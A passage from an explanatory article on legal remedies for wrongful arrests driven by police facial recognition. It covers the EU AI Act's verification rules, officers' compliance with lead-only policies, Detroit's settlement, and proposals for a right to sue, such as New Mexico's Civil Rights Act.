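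Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police if lawmakers consider this disproportionate. When police search for a particular suspect, they also need approval from a judge or an equivalent authority no later than 48 hours after the search. They don't need this approval to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. Most of the American arrests began with that kind of search.

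The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act's separate limits on police use of live facial recognition in public places have applied since February 2025.

The Act lets an injured person complain to a regulator but gives them no right to damages. Each member state decides whether its regulators may fine public bodies. For compensation, the person would have to rely on national law or on the EU's 2016 directive on police data, under which a force that handles someone's data unlawfully must pay for the resulting harm. Alvi Choudhury's data protection claim in Britain relies on a similar rule.

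### Do officers follow lead-only rules?

Officers often do not follow them, as The Washington Post's review of arrest records showed.

McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that Jacksonville police treated facial recognition candidates as probable cause, although the sheriff has said he would not accept that.

New York's police ran about 26,000 searches, and about 8,700 of them, a third, skipped a supervisor's check, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). The source is a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software. A missed check does not mean that police made a wrongful arrest, or any arrest, but it exposes a weakness in rules that only the department enforces. If supervisors are skipping the checks, they are unlikely to discipline detectives for doing the same.

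Detroit's settlement addresses that weakness by letting a court enforce the rules, but police there now run too few searches to tell whether officers follow the rules more closely.

### Should injured people have a direct right to sue?

Perritt, a law professor who defends police use of facial recognition, argues that existing procedures are the remedy. He writes that anyone wrongly accused suffers expense and distress, whether or not software played a part, and that the law already tests probable cause through bail hearings, grand juries and preliminary hearings.

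Those tests have failed in several of the known cases. A grand jury indicted Osorio, a municipal judge ordered a trial for Killinger, and Christopher Gatlin could not afford his bond. These hearings usually test the police's account of the evidence, so they are a poor safeguard when that account leaves out the search. Even when a hearing frees an innocent person, it does not compensate them for the time they have already lost.

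Perritt's comparison with other accused people is harder to answer. Suppose a witness picks an innocent man from an ordinary lineup, and software leads police to another innocent man. Both are jailed and lose their jobs. A law that compensated only the second man would be hard to justify to the first, unless it was meant to make police use the software more carefully.

That purpose is a serious one, because a department that runs a search does not currently bear most of the cost of a mistake. Detroit ran 353 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and one led to a known wrongful arrest. If the city had to pay $300,000 for each such arrest, the amount Robert Williams received, the average cost per search would be:

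$300,000 ÷ 353 ≈ $850

One arrest is too few for a reliable rate. But if the true figure is anywhere near this, a department would save money by having a detective spend a few hours checking where each suspect had been.

Automatic payment would have drawbacks. Prosecutors drop cases against guilty people too, so someone would have to decide who was innocent. Departments might also keep fewer records of their searches, or ask outsiders to run them, to avoid paying. A law could counter this by making the arresting agency pay no matter who ran the search, and by presuming that a missing record would have favored the plaintiff.

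A state could instead make it easier to sue over any unlawful arrest, which would treat both innocent men alike. New Mexico's Civil Rights Act of 2021 lets people sue a public body for violating the state constitution, bars qualified immunity as a defense, and caps recovery at $2 million. Colorado removed the same defense in 2020 for similar suits against officers.

Under a law like New Mexico's, Osorio would not need an earlier court decision about software, and he could make the city pay without proving a city policy or custom. Woodruff would still have had to show that police lacked probable cause, even though the victim had picked her photograph. To change the outcome of her case, a legislature would also have to adopt Detroit's rule that a match and a lineup together are not enough for an arrest.
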